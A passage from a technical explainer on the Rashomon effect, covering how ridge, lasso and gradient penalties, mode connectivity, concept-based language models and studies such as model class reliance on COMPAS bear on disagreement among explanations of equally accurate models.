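| no upper limit | 0 | 1.98 | 0.0396 | 1% |

The input gradient of a linear model is its weights. At λ = 0.3564, salary has therefore lost 90% of its attribution, and two features that were equally important now differ in importance by a factor of almost 19. The predictions have changed too, but typically by only 9% of the target's standard deviation.

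Removing one of the features reduces accuracy only slightly because they are so similar. If their correlation is r, removing one leaves a further (1 − r)/2 of the target's variance unexplained, which is 1% here but 5% when r is 0.9 and 25% when r is 0.5.

The weights (0.1, 1.882) also add little error only while salary and deposits stay correlated. If the two became uncorrelated and the target remained their sum, these weights would have an error of 1.59, or 79% of the target's new variance of 2, while the weights (1, 1) would still have no error. Testing on held-out data from the original source would not reveal this problem, because the two features are still correlated there.

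### Ridge and lasso on the same data

Ridge regression penalises both weights, by λ(w₁² + w₂²). To see its effect, let s be the average of the two weights and d half the difference between them, so that w₁ = s + d and w₂ = s − d. The error becomes

3.96(1 − s)² + 0.04d².

The data therefore constrain the average 99 times as strongly as the difference. Ridge adds a penalty of 2λs² + 2λd², which weights the two equally, so it shrinks the difference by a much larger proportion. It multiplies the best-fitting average by 1.98/(1.98 + λ) and the best-fitting difference by 0.02/(0.02 + λ). At λ = 0.3564, these factors are 0.85 and 0.05.

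For our target, the best difference between the weights is zero, so ridge gives weights of 0.85 and 0.85. If the target were instead twice the salary and did not depend on deposits, the right weights would be 2 and 0, but ridge would give 0.90 and 0.79. So nearly equal weights in a ridge model are weak evidence that two correlated features matter equally.

The result also depends on units. If deposits were recorded in a unit ten times smaller, their values would be ten times larger, so the weight needed would be ten times smaller and its penalty a hundred times smaller. Ridge could then put most of the weight on deposits. Rescaling both features to the same variance removes this advantage, but the analyst also chooses whether to rescale.

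The lasso penalises absolute values, λ(|w₁| + |w₂|). The penalty is 2λ for (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so it doesn't favour any of them. The choice then depends on the error, which is an unreliable guide in a small sample. With 100 cases and noise with a standard deviation of one, the estimated gap between the two weights has a standard error of about one. One sample might give weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and another might give the reverse.

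Ridge removes most of the gap between the weights of two correlated features. The lasso lowers both weights by the same amount, which preserves the gap until the smaller weight reaches zero. This is why the lasso often drops one of the two features, and why the one it drops can change from sample to sample.

### The ridge ellipsoid

In this regression the Rashomon set is an ellipse in the plane of the two weights. For p features, ridge regression gives an ellipsoid, and the proof takes one line. Let A be the matrix whose entries are the average products of each pair of features, and let ŵ be the weights that minimise error plus penalty. The objective is quadratic and its slope at ŵ is zero, so

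objective(w) − objective(ŵ) = (w − ŵ)ᵀ(A + λI)(w − ŵ),

where I is the identity matrix. The Rashomon set contains every w for which the right-hand side is at most θ. If a₁, …, aₚ are the eigenvalues of A, which measure how much the data vary along each axis of the ellipsoid, then axis i has a half-length of √(θ/(aᵢ + λ)). The volume is

Vₚ θ^(p/2) / √((a₁ + λ)(a₂ + λ) … (aₚ + λ)),

where Vₚ is the volume of a ball of radius one in p dimensions.

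In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02. With θ = 0.04 and no penalty, the half-lengths are 0.14 and 1.41, and the area is 0.63. A ridge penalty with λ = 0.3564 reduces the half-lengths to 0.13 and 0.33, and the area to 0.13. The short axis shrinks by 8% and the long axis by 77%.

As Semenova and colleagues point out, the volume of the set in least-squares regression depends on the features and not on the target. The target only determines the set's centre, so replacing it with random noise would leave the volume unchanged, provided θ stayed the same. A large volume here shows that the features overlap, but not whether they predict anything.

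### Choosing from the set or redefining it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a good model can leave out salary. Following Fisher and colleagues, she finds the lowest and highest weights on salary across the Rashomon set. If she defines the set by error alone, with θ = 0.04, the weight runs from about 0 to 2, so salary is dispensable. Adding the ridge penalty to the loss, with λ = 0.3564 and the same θ, narrows the range to between 0.60 and 1.10, and salary then appears necessary in every model in the set.

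The data are identical in the two cases, so the second conclusion comes from the penalty. Sets defined by penalised loss, such as those Xin and colleagues list for decision trees, are useful for finding models that are both accurate and simple. To find out what the data support, it is safer to define the set by unpenalised loss and use the penalty only to choose a member.

The chosen model isn't guaranteed to be a member, though. Training with a penalty minimises the total of error and penalty, so the chosen model's total cannot exceed that of the most accurate model. Rearranging this gives

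excess error ≤ λ × (penalty term of the most accurate model − penalty term of the chosen model),

where the penalty terms leave out λ. For ridge, the term for (1, 1) is 2, so any λ up to 0.02 is certain to keep the excess within 0.04. The bound is cautious, since the ridge model actually stays in the set until λ reaches about 0.22.

At λ = 0.3564, the ridge model has weights of 0.85 and 0.85 and an excess error of 0.092, which puts it outside the set. Penalising only salary at the same strength gives a model with an excess error of 0.032, which is inside the set. Increasing that penalty can never move the model outside, because even removing salary raises the error by only 0.0396. The salary penalty therefore almost reverses the explanation with a smaller loss of accuracy than ridge, which still gives the two features equal importance.

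The explanation depends on which models a penalty favours, and we can choose the penalty accordingly. Semenova and colleagues mention that a large Rashomon set may contain models that rely more on features we can trust, and a penalty could be designed to favour these.

### Penalising a neural network's explanation

A neural network has no single weight for salary, so a penalty on its weights cannot target one input. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) penalises the input gradient instead. In a linear model the input gradient for salary is w₁, so the lender's penalty λw₁² is a simple case of the same idea. Ross first published much of this work in 2017, with Hughes and Doshi-Velez, as *Right for the Right Reasons*.

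In one motivating case, a model that predicted risk for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk, because the hospital had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and they had done well. The pattern in the data was real, but using it to decide who needed care would have been dangerous.

Ross's method asks someone to mark, for any training example, the features that should not matter. Training then minimises

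prediction loss + λ₁ × (squared input gradients at the marked features) + λ₂ × (squared weights).

The penalty uses the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over all classes. Ross chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, and even that gradient should be small far from the decision boundary. The penalty is soft because people make mistakes when they mark features.

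Gradients are also fast enough to compute at every training step. On one image data set, each gradient explanation took 45 millionths of a second on Ross's laptop. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the input, took 1.54 seconds per explanation.

The experiments used small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons. In a toy data set of five-by-five images, two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. The network learned the corner rule at every random restart. When Ross penalised gradients at the corners, it learned the top-middle rule instead. Training a pool of networks from different random starts would therefore have found only one of the two rules.

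The network needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to switch rules, though 50 were enough if every training batch included some. It used a mixture of both rules in a wide range of settings between the two extremes.

Decoy MNIST is a harder test. Ross added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. On ordinary MNIST, the network had 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test. When Ross marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary MNIST.

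A network that ignores the square should reach around 98% accuracy in training, about the same as on ordinary digits. It would be in the same Rashomon set as the network that relies on the square if the tolerance were two percentage points, but not if it were one. Two networks that differ by less than two points in training accuracy can therefore differ by about 40 points on data where the shortcut fails.

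Another test combined two unrelated tables, one with four measurements of iris flowers and one with 30 measurements of breast tumours. The network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, and 81% when Ross removed the iris measurements from the test set. When trained with a penalty on the iris gradients, the network was almost equally accurate with or without the iris measurements.

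Randomising the square or removing the iris data checks whether the network's behaviour has changed, so these tests are better evidence than the gradients alone. A penalty on gradients makes them small, but a network can have a small gradient at one point and still depend on the feature further away.

The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose by validation accuracy. Validation data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so the setting with the best accuracy may leave the shortcut in place. Ross recommends raising λ₁ until the prediction and explanation terms of the loss are about equal at the start of training. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ made the network's predictions no better than guessing.

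A penalty's effect on accuracy also depends on the amount of data. On the toy images, penalising every pixel except the corners gave 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while the unpenalised network needed almost 10,000. Penalising the corners lowered accuracy until there were enough examples, perhaps because the top-middle rule is harder to learn.

### Finding another explanation

Often nobody knows which features are misleading. For these cases Ross proposes a procedure called "find another explanation":

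1. Train a network without marking anything.
2. For each example, mark the features whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert can then look through the resulting networks and choose between them.

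On the toy images, the first network learned the corner rule and the second learned the top-middle rule. The third had noisy gradients and did no better than chance, which is the correct result because no third rule exists. Ross warns that the third network's accuracy may be misleading, because its penalty was a thousand times stronger than the second network's.

The results on the other data sets were more mixed. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the test accuracy for ordinary digits, but by the last repetition some networks were using the grey squares again. On the iris and tumour data, the first network relied heavily on the iris measurements. Later networks had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy.

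The remaining data set consisted of messages from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. The starting network was 94% accurate. The words the networks relied on changed with each repetition and mostly remained sensible, but test accuracy was unstable. Ross suggests that the number of good networks found is a rough measure of how redundant a data set is.

The procedure can also miss explanations that exist. Ross describes two classes of points, one with both coordinates positive and one with both negative. Either coordinate alone separates them perfectly. But the first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates, so the procedure marks them both, and every later network gets the same penalty on both.

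The procedure would fail in the same way on the salary example. The first model has weights of (1, 1), so the procedure would mark both features. The next penalty would then be ordinary ridge, which gives equal weights again. The procedure would never find (2, 0) or (0, 2), although both are in the set. Ross proposes training several networks together to avoid this problem.

### Paths between trained networks

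The salary and deposits models lie in one connected set. We can move from (2, 0) to (0, 2) in a straight line through (1, 1), and the error never exceeds 0.04. By contrast, the straight line between the parameters of two separately trained neural networks usually passes through settings with high loss.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) that a simple curve can often avoid the high ground. They kept two trained networks, A and B, as the ends of a curve

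(1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)M + t²B,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and M is a third setting of the parameters that bends the curve. They then trained only M, to make the loss low at random points along the curve. For several image classifiers, the loss stayed nearly constant the whole way. Networks a short distance along the curve made noticeably different predictions from those at the end, so the path does not merely run through copies of one function.

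Such paths have led to speculation that all the networks on one path share some internal structure. Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) call a connected region of this kind a Rashomon ridge in *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, a forum post written after a week-and-a-half research sprint. They define a network's skeleton as the weights and neurons it cannot lose without performing much worse. They argue that small steps at constant loss cannot radically change how a network works, so every network on a ridge should have the same skeleton.

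To test whether regularisation and pruning reduce different networks to the same skeleton, researchers trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained both further with a lasso penalty and deleted all weights below a threshold of up to 0.05, which hardly changed accuracy. Networks with the same skeleton should also behave alike on unfamiliar images, so the researchers compared the two networks' predictions on handwritten digits. Most pairs of predictions had a cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical, but regularisation and pruning did not bring the networks clearly closer together.

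Udell and colleagues conclude that one of their premises is wrong: either the ridges are harder to travel along than they assumed, or networks on a ridge don't share their machinery. Charlie Steiner commented on the post that the machinery could change if unused neurons gradually turned into a different model, which was then switched on as the original was switched off. Peter Park, a co-author, agreed that this was possible. Udell and colleagues had already answered a similar objection in the post, arguing that an optimal network has no second set of machinery in reserve.

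The earlier regression with two identical inputs refutes that reply. All the models on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2) are optimal, and each step along it can be as small as we like, yet the model at the start uses only the first input and the one at the end uses only the second. The choice of penalty may also have been part of the problem. The lasso penalty is the same all along that line, so there was little reason to expect it to bring two different networks to the same solution.

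In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether networks that rely on different cues can be joined by a path of low loss. They define two networks as having similar mechanisms if the same changes to an input leave both networks' outputs unchanged. They argue that if no straight path of low loss joins two networks, even after allowing for the reordering of neurons, the networks use different mechanisms, even if a curved path does join them.

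This matters in practice for fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on new data. In their experiments, which added artificial cues to images, ordinary fine-tuning could fail to stop a network from relying on a misleading cue. They propose a form of fine-tuning that deliberately breaks the straight connection to the original network.

Finding a straight path of low loss between two models doesn't prove that they work alike. Such a path joins (2, 0) and (0, 2), but these models have different mechanisms by Lubana's definition, because one ignores deposits and the other ignores salary.

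### A language model trained to use named concepts

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, is the largest attempt so far to build explanations into training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* as an answer to the Rashomon effect. They argue that even a faithful explanation of an ordinary model describes one arbitrary member of the set, so training should constrain which explanations are possible.

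A language model turns each position in a text into a list of numbers, h, and a final linear layer converts h into a score for every possible token (a word or part of a word). Steerling splits h into three parts before that layer:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The known part is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, such as topics and tones of writing. The unknown part is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts.

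Training adds three losses to the usual prediction loss. One rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts in a passage, another trains the unknown part to account for what the known part leaves out, and the third discourages the two parts from carrying the same information. Training also sometimes deletes the unknown part at random, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts don't explain, so the three parts always add up to the original h. The split therefore doesn't restrict what the model can compute when it is in use. The extra losses and the random deletions select the model, so the method is closer to a penalty than to a hard constraint.

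Removing the remainder altogether would be a hard constraint, since every score would then have to come from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a comparison at one billion parameters, but kept the remainder because the model lost too much capability without it.

### What the constraint cost

To measure how the softer version affects performance, the team trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Some models predicted text from left to right, and others were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. For both types, the lowest loss fell as a power of the computing used. The exponent for left-to-right models was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it.

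A difference in exponents means that the gap in loss changes with scale. Taken literally, these figures mean that the models with the module catch up with the others and eventually overtake them. The paper instead calls the difference a small, fixed offset and concludes that the increase in loss from interpretability does not grow with scale.

Madsen and colleagues give a more mundane explanation for the steeper slope. The concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model but only 4% in an eight-billion-parameter model, so it handicaps the smallest models most. The penalty shows no sign of growing within the range tested, but the results don't establish its size for a large model.

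Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size from other organisations scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. Those models used different training data and between two and 16 times as much computing, and they date from 2023 to early 2025. The team also traced some of Steerling's shortfall to masking too much of the text late in training, which damaged its general knowledge, and to training data that contained too little mathematics and code. Measuring how much the concepts themselves lower the score would require a second model of the same size, trained in the same way without them.

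### What the evaluation measured

After the main training and a shorter second stage, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the scores by the paper's measure. This figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels during training. The measure also adds the absolute values of the contributions. If known concepts contributed +10 to a token's score, unknown concepts −9 and the remainder +1, the concepts would account for 95% by this measure, although the remainder supplied half of the final score of 2.

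Another measure is how well each concept's name fits the tokens the concept promotes most. A language model rated this fit from 1 to 5 for a sample of concepts, and the average was 3.77. In the smaller models, this rating and the other three measures improved with more compute. Three of the four measures track what the extra losses were designed to achieve, so their improvement mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

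The human study tested the concept library rather than the model. Nine people viewed lists of words typical of 100 concepts and judged in 55% of their responses that the words formed a recognisable idea. In a second round, with 34 concepts, people rated the fit of automatically generated names at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is good evidence that the names suit the texts, but it doesn't show that the model's internal variable for a concept contains only what its name describes.

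Interventions come closer to testing that. The team added a concept's vector to the model's internal state, and a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and how good the writing was. The averages were 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Before the second training stage, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team pushed them. In a direct comparison, training the model to respond to these interventions barely changed its benchmark scores.

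Further training to follow instructions raised the share credited to concepts to 89.3%. But the measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts also rose, from 1.55 to 2.86, so the two were less clearly separated.

Madsen and colleagues say that their method constrains the Rashomon set because the explanations from every training run must use the same list of concepts. A shared list makes explanations easier to compare, but they can still disagree. For example, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) apply to the same two features, but each relies on a different one. Two runs of Steerling could also give the same concepts very different scores. The scaling experiments don't test this, because they compare models of different sizes rather than repeated runs of the same one.

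## How far explanations differ among equally accurate models

We can measure how far explanations differ by training the same kind of model many times and comparing the results, or by calculating the least and the most that any good model relies on a feature. Repeated training shows the differences practitioners are likely to meet but can miss parts of the Rashomon set. Calculating these limits covers the whole set, though so far researchers can do it only for fairly simple hypothesis spaces.

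### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues take the second approach with model class reliance, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature across the Rashomon set. Reliance is the ratio of a model's loss after shuffling the feature to its loss before. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model depends much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy.

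For a linear model with two features and squared error, the reliance on the first feature is

MR = 1 + 2w₁(Cov(y, x₁) − w₂Cov(x₁, x₂)) / e,

where Cov is the covariance and e is the model's error before shuffling. In the salary and deposits regression the best model had no error, so we have to add some noise to the target before the ratio makes sense. With noise of variance 1, the covariance of the target with salary is 1.98, and the formula gives:

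| Weights (salary, deposits) | Error | Error after shuffling salary | Reliance on salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.52 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 1.01 | 5.48 | 5.4 |
| 2, 0 | 1.04 | 8.96 | 8.6 |

The first and last rows are, to within rounding, the extremes of the Rashomon set when θ = 0.04, so model class reliance ranges from 1.0 to 8.6. When θ = 0.01, it ranges from 1.5 to 5.4. Some models with up to 4% more error than the best therefore don't need salary, but every model with at most 1% more error uses it.

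With many features we can't tabulate the models like this. Fisher and colleagues instead choose a number γ and find the model that minimises

error after shuffling + γ × error before shuffling.

Call this minimum h, and let c be the cut-off for the Rashomon set. For any model f in the set, h is at most e(f) × (MR(f) + γ), which is at most c × (MR(f) + γ). Rearranging gives

MR(f) ≥ h/c − γ,

so a single minimisation gives a lower limit for every model in the set. In the example with θ = 0.01, the cut-off is 1.01. Choosing γ = 49 leads to the model with weights 0.5 and 1.5, for which h is 51.01, and the lower limit is 51.01/1.01 − 49 = 1.5. This agrees with the table. A binary search finds the γ that gives the tightest limit, and a similar search gives the upper one. For linear models each step is a quadratic problem with a known method of solution. For neural networks, where even finding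 the model with the lowest loss is an unsolved problem, nobody could compute the range when Fisher and colleagues wrote.

Analysts often test a feature's importance by removing it and retraining the model. In the example, removing salary raises the error only from 1 to 1.04, which suggests that salary hardly matters, although the best model has a reliance of 3 on it. Retraining shows whether other features can replace salary, while model reliance measures how much worse a given model would perform without it.

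When features are correlated, shuffling creates borrowers who barely exist in the data, such as those with high salaries and tiny deposits, and the model's errors on them count towards the importance measure. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which shuffles salary only among borrowers with the same deposits. In the example with θ = 0.04, this shrinks the range from 1.0–8.6 to about 1.0–1.15, because deposits already contain most of the information in salary. Exact matches are rare when features are continuous, so the conditional version usually requires an extra assumption, for instance that salaries vary around their expected value by the same amount at every level of deposits.

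### Race and sex in COMPAS scores

COMPAS is the name of both the reoffending data set mentioned earlier and a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The tool's developer does not publish the model. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much the scores depend on race and sex, so they trained their own models to predict the score for violent reoffending. Because these models predict the score, the results are not direct evidence of who reoffends.

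They used data on 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, all recorded as African-American or Caucasian. Their models predict a defendant's score from how similar the defendant is to each of 500 others, with a cap on the complexity of the resulting function. They used those 500 defendants to choose the settings and train a reference model, and the other 2,873 to calculate reliance. The tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated loss, which is estimated by testing each model on cases left out of its training.

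| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range across the set | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

So shuffling race and sex together raises the loss of any good model by at most 56%. This upper limit could not have been inferred from the reference model alone, whose loss rises by 9% (a ratio of 1.09).

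To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one of their good models relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through proxies not in the data. Nobody can check this assumption without access to COMPAS. Low reliance on recorded race also doesn't rule out an indirect effect of race. Arrest rates differ between racial groups, so the number of prior offences, which this analysis treats as an acceptable feature, may partly stand in for race.

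No model under the regularisation's cap on complexity, accurate or inaccurate, has a reliance above 3.61 on age, prior offences and charge. The cap therefore sets the upper limit for this group of features, and COMPAS could rely on them more heavily.

### Three sources of disagreement

Fisher and colleagues keep the data and the importance measure fixed, so their ranges reflect only differences between models. In comparisons of trained models, two attributions for the same input may differ because the models differ, because the explanation methods differ, or because one method gives different results each time it runs. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023), a peer-reviewed conference paper, examines these causes one at a time.

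They trained small neural networks on three tables of measurements (of dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and larger ones on news articles. They then applied five attribution methods: the plain input gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input; LIME; and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a random sample of feature combinations.

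The same method can give vastly different attributions each time it is run, because of random variation. When the researchers ran KernelSHAP ten times on each tumour case with 25 samples per run, the average distance between the resulting attributions was about 83,000. With 50 samples it was 0.45, and with 125 it was 0.21. The distance at 25 samples was probably so large because KernelSHAP estimates one coefficient per feature, and 25 samples can't determine 30 coefficients. Yet 25 was the default in the software they used. Networks also differed by a factor of up to 12 in how many samples they needed, so a setting that works for one network may be too low for another with the same accuracy.

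Attributions also change with the explanation method, as the earlier credit example showed for gradients and SHAP. Müller and colleagues ranked the ten possible pairs of methods from most to least similar for each network, and compared the rankings across networks. The average rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the data and the measure of similarity. The pairs that disagreed most on one network therefore tended to disagree most on others, but there were many exceptions, and no ranking held across all the data sets.

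### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

To isolate differences between models, Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each table and 20 on the news articles. They used the same data in the same order for every network and varied only the random starting weights. They kept only the networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best, which left 99 for the beans, all 100 for the tumours, 51 for the radar signals and all 20 for the news. Accuracy varied much less than this tolerance allowed, with a standard deviation of only about one point on each data set. The networks also gave nearly the same probabilities to the classes.

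The researchers then compared the attributions of every pair of networks, using the same method for both and enough samples to suppress most of the random variation. They included only inputs that both networks put in the same class, so conflicting predictions could not explain the differences. They measured how much the networks' lists of most important features overlapped, with or without requiring the signs to match, and the Euclidean distance between the two attributions.

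The lists of important features differed widely in nearly every combination of data and method. Euclidean distances were often smaller and more uniform, especially for gradient methods on the tabular data. Both results are possible because a small difference in scores can change the ranking. For example, if two features score 0.03 and 0.02 in one network and 0.02 and 0.03 in another, the distance between the attributions is only 0.014, but the top-ranked feature is different. Someone who reads explanations as rankings will therefore see more disagreement than the distances suggest.

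Müller and colleagues show these distances as histograms without averages, and they rescaled some of the Euclidean distances by the largest value observed. Their results are good evidence that explanations vary widely between networks, but they don't show how much variation is typical elsewhere. Watson and colleagues had already reported distinct explanations from identical architectures in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), and the later experiments extended this to many more networks and other kinds of data.

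Retraining a model changes its explanations unintentionally. A company that replaces its model with a newly trained copy may therefore give customers different reasons for the same decisions, and it can't reuse stored explanations from the old model.

### Whether more data brings agreement

In the preprint *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations converge as the training sample grows. They used five public data sets, ranging from 100 to 18,876 cases, and chose the three best of 17 model types for each. They trained these models on samples of 16 cases, 32 cases and so on, calculated SHAP values, and compared each model's values with a consensus.

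On the reoffending, diabetes and heart disease data, explanations tended to agree more closely with the consensus when samples were larger, with rank correlations of 0.77, 0.86 and 0.88. With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied a great deal. Poiret and colleagues suggest using such experiments as a kind of power analysis, to find out how much data an explanation requires.

The other two data sets showed no significant trend. On the student performance data, the models were accurate and agreed closely from the start. On the German credit data, the chosen models were hardly better than chance by one of the measures, so they were not really a set of good models. Their explanations still agreed more at the smallest sample sizes than at intermediate ones, which shows that agreement alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

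The consensus was the average of the same models' SHAP values at the largest sample size. Each model's final explanation was therefore part of the consensus, so some of the apparent convergence would occur even if the models never came to agree. Poiret and colleagues also measured how consistent a single type of model was when they varied its training data. This consistency increased with sample size on three data sets, but only the reoffending result remained significant at the 5% level after they corrected for multiple tests.

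Unlike Müller's experiment, this one doesn't isolate differences between models, because it varies the model type, settings and training cases together. It also concerns the models that training selects. These can converge, even though a Rashomon set with a fixed θ above zero does not shrink to a single model however much data there is.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

When a data set is small, the range of a variable's importance across good models can change from sample to sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) made 500 resamples of an artificial data set of 124 cases, each by drawing 124 cases at random with repeats allowed. They found all the good decision trees for each resample, and the number of trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. On their importance scale, where 0 means unimportant, the range for one variable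 was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would therefore call the variable dispensable based on the first resample but essential based on the second.

Their solution is to average over resamples. For any level of importance k, the Rashomon Importance Distribution is

RID(k) = the average, over resamples, of the share of good models with importance at most k.

Suppose there are three resamples, with the following results for one feature.

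| Resample | Importance in each good model | Share at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0.2 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0 |

The average share is 1/6, so RID(0) is 1/6 and the feature has an importance above zero with probability 5/6. Putting all seven models in one pool would have given 6/7. The two differ because RID weights each resample equally, so a resample with thousands of good models doesn't dominate the result. A model that is good in many resamples also counts more than one that is good in only a few.

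The method works with almost any bounded measure of importance, but it needs the whole Rashomon set for every resample. When the paper appeared, this limited the method to decision trees, linear models and some close relatives of linear models. With 738 resamples, the estimate is within 0.05 of the value that infinitely many resamples would give, with 95% confidence. This guarantee doesn't cover error from unrepresentative original data.

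To draw conclusions about the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues must also assume that as the losses of the good models approach those of the true process, their variable importances approach the true importances. This assumption holds in the salary example because only weights close to (1, 1) have an error close to the minimum. It would fail if deposits were an exact copy of salary, because the weights (2, 0) would then fit as well as (1, 1).

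The probabilities also depend on how many models of each kind the hypothesis space contains. If we add a copy of a useful feature, some of the good trees will use the copy instead, so the share that rely on the original falls even though the data contain no new information. A probability of 5/6 therefore describes the good models in a particular space, not the probability that the feature matters in the world.

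In tests on four artificial data sets, RID and four other methods separated the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones. Donnelly and colleagues also used one data set to predict how important each variable would be to the true process on 500 new data sets. RID's intervals contained the correct value about 95% of the time, while each alternative they tested failed almost completely for at least one variable.

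They then looked for genes associated with high levels of HIV in infected cells. They selected a balanced sample of 14,614 cells from 74,031, all from two donors, and narrowed the data to 100 variables. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. Three other genes that the method highlighted were already known to be linked to HIV, which lends the result some credibility, but nobody had yet tested LINC00486 for such a link in the laboratory.

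The model class reliance range for LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of the resamples, which means that in each of those, at least one good model did without the gene. Donnelly and colleagues regard this as a failure of the range, since it could not show whether the gene was important. They describe their own result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, but the evidence supports the weaker claim that most good trees use it.

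### Statements on which every good model agrees

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) report a statement about an attribution only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees with it, so they don't need to weight the models. Each statement is about a single prediction, for example "this feature raised the score" or "this feature mattered more than that one".

One example uses five neural networks trained on artificial data with four features. The first two features play identical roles in the true function, and the fourth has no effect. All five networks fit well, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target whose standard deviation is 4.91. For one input, the SHAP values of the averaged networks were 3.90, 4.65, 2.23 and −0.15 for the four features.

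Ranking the features by these averages wrongly puts the second ahead of the first, since the two are equivalent at this input. Four of the five networks give the same order, but the one with the second-lowest error reverses it. Laberge and colleagues therefore make no claim about the order of the first two features. They do report that both matter more than the third, because this holds in all five networks. They leave out the fourth feature because its effect is positive in some networks and negative in others.

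The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered. If it ranks one feature above another, averaging the attributions of separately trained models gives the same order, as long as those models are in the Rashomon set. The partial order differs from the average only in ranking fewer pairs.

Five networks are a small sample, and a sixth might break the consensus. For linear models we can check the whole set, because it is an ellipsoid and the attributions are weighted sums of the model's weights. Over the set, any weighted sum a·w has a lowest and highest value of

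a·ŵ ± √(θ aᵀA⁻¹a),

where ŵ is the best model and A is the matrix of average products used earlier for the ridge ellipsoid. Take an applicant whose salary and deposits are both one standard deviation above average, so that her SHAP values equal the weights. With θ = 0.01, each attribution lies between 0.50 and 1.50, and every good model agrees that both features raised her score. The difference between the two attributions runs from −1 to 1, so the models don't agree about which mattered more. With θ = 0.04, the lower limit for each attribution falls just below zero, and we lose the agreement about the signs as well.

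Similar calculations are possible for kernel ridge regression and random forests. The method requires attributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline average. It also requires that the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP meets these conditions but permutation importance does not.

A higher tolerance admits more models, and a statement is kept only if it holds in all of them. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements kept at each tolerance, and choose a value near a bend in this plot. They did this for 1,446 house sales, using models that add up a separate curve for each feature, and chose a tolerance of $200 above the lowest error. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, poor materials and a small ground floor were the main reasons for the low price in all the good models. In the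 best model, the lack of a garage also lowered the predicted price, but the sign of this effect differed among the good models, so the partial order leaves the garage out.

Laberge and colleagues had already removed one feature from every strongly correlated pair in these data, because they expected competing models to rely on different members of a pair. A partial order on the original 79 features would probably have contained fewer statements.

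They also compared three hypothesis spaces, with curves made of straight, quadratic or cubic pieces. They expected the simplest space to give the most agreement, but its statements disappeared fastest as the tolerance increased. They suspect that the best straight-line model fitted the data worse, so the same extra tolerance let in poorer models. A simpler hypothesis space therefore does not reliably make explanations agree.

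### When the range is wide

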